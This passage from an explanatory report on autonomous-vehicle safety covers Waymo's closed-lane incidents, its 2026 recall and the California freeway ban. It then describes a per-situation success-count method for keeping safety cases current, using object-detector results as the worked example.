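Closed-lane incidents then recurred. Rivers, who read the November recall documents, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. The November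 recall covers 4,488 vehicles with either of Waymo's two latest driving systems. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual, said the events caused no collisions or injuries, and was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

Monitoring brought a quick response, but only after cars had driven into the zones. Waymo's committee met within a day of both the five entries in Phoenix and the seven in the Bay Area, yet two rounds of repairs did not end the problem. The public record doesn't establish whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as the spring ones. It also doesn't include how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether the June update lowered the rate of entries. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, Waymo would have needed about 3,000 independent closures without an entry, by the zero-failure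 formula. It resumed freeway driving nine days after the first cars got the update, though it could also have tested the software in simulation and on closed roads.

The seven cars' mistakes on 18 May were not independent, because cars with the same software are likely to misread a row of cones in the same way. They will keep doing so until someone changes the software or moves the cones, whereas when a human driver misreads the cones, the next driver may still read them correctly. Regulators have begun to address this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October that the next phase of the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures.

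If the autumn's eleven closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, a study of crash rates would count all of them as ordinary safe driving. Waymo's claim that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do is therefore compatible with California's claim that they endangered construction workers. This gives regulators a strong reason to require reports of traffic violations and near misses as well as crashes.

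### Feeding road data back into the safety case

A safety case would have gone out of date several times during 2026 if nobody updated it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out a research agenda, but not a finished procedure that a regulator could adopt. It describes a gap between machine learning, where researchers mostly pursue good average performance, and safety engineering, where rare failures matter most. Its priorities include better engineering of training data, ways to detect conditions a system has not met before, and methods for evaluating systems that contain learned components.

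Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose one way to keep part of a safety case current. Their method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and counts a component's successes and failures in each. The data can come from running the component in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs without influencing the car.

With *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, and no prior reason to expect either, the estimated chance of success is

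(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2),

and the uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. The uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. If the car can't tell which situation it is in, the method splits each observation. For example, when fog is 80% likely, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures in fog and 0.2 to those in clear weather.

Herd and colleagues tried this with an object detector on labelled road photographs, counting each person in a photograph as one observation:

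| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The detector did much worse in fog at dawn or dusk, where it found only 5 of 22 people, compared with 65% overall. The estimate is rough with so few people, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%, still well below the overall rate. Even that interval may be too narrow, since several of the 22 could be in the same photograph. Herd and colleagues treat this as a case where detection looks adequate and engineers merely need more tests, which seems too generous for such a low detection rate. Their practical advice to keep the car out of such conditions or collect more data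 there first is sound either way.

They also combine the situations into one overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs. The estimate is again 65%. Its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the simple pooled figure but still less than 0.002, so a manager who looked only at this figure, and not at the separate rows, would miss the fog problem too.

Wrong information about driving conditions can corrupt estimates of a detector's performance. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labeled some clear-day results as foggy dawn, the detector appeared to perform better in fog than it really did. Even a small share of mislabeled results had a visible effect because there was so little real foggy-dawn data to outweigh them.

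About ten of every 10,000 bus encounters would involve a low-mounted stop arm. If the detector missed all ten and the results had rows only for weather and light, the misses would be scattered across those rows and would not expose the fault. If someone had thought to add a row for low-mounted arms, the estimated chance of detection in that row would be 1/12, or about 8%, which would make the fault obvious.

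A safety case for the whole car would also have to combine such counts across perception, prediction and planning, which Herd and colleagues leave to future work. Someone or something also has to recognise each failure for it to be counted. In this test, people had already labelled the photographs. On the road, a car that misses a school bus's stop arm and drives on may record nothing unusual. In Austin, the school district's own bus cameras recorded many of the violations.
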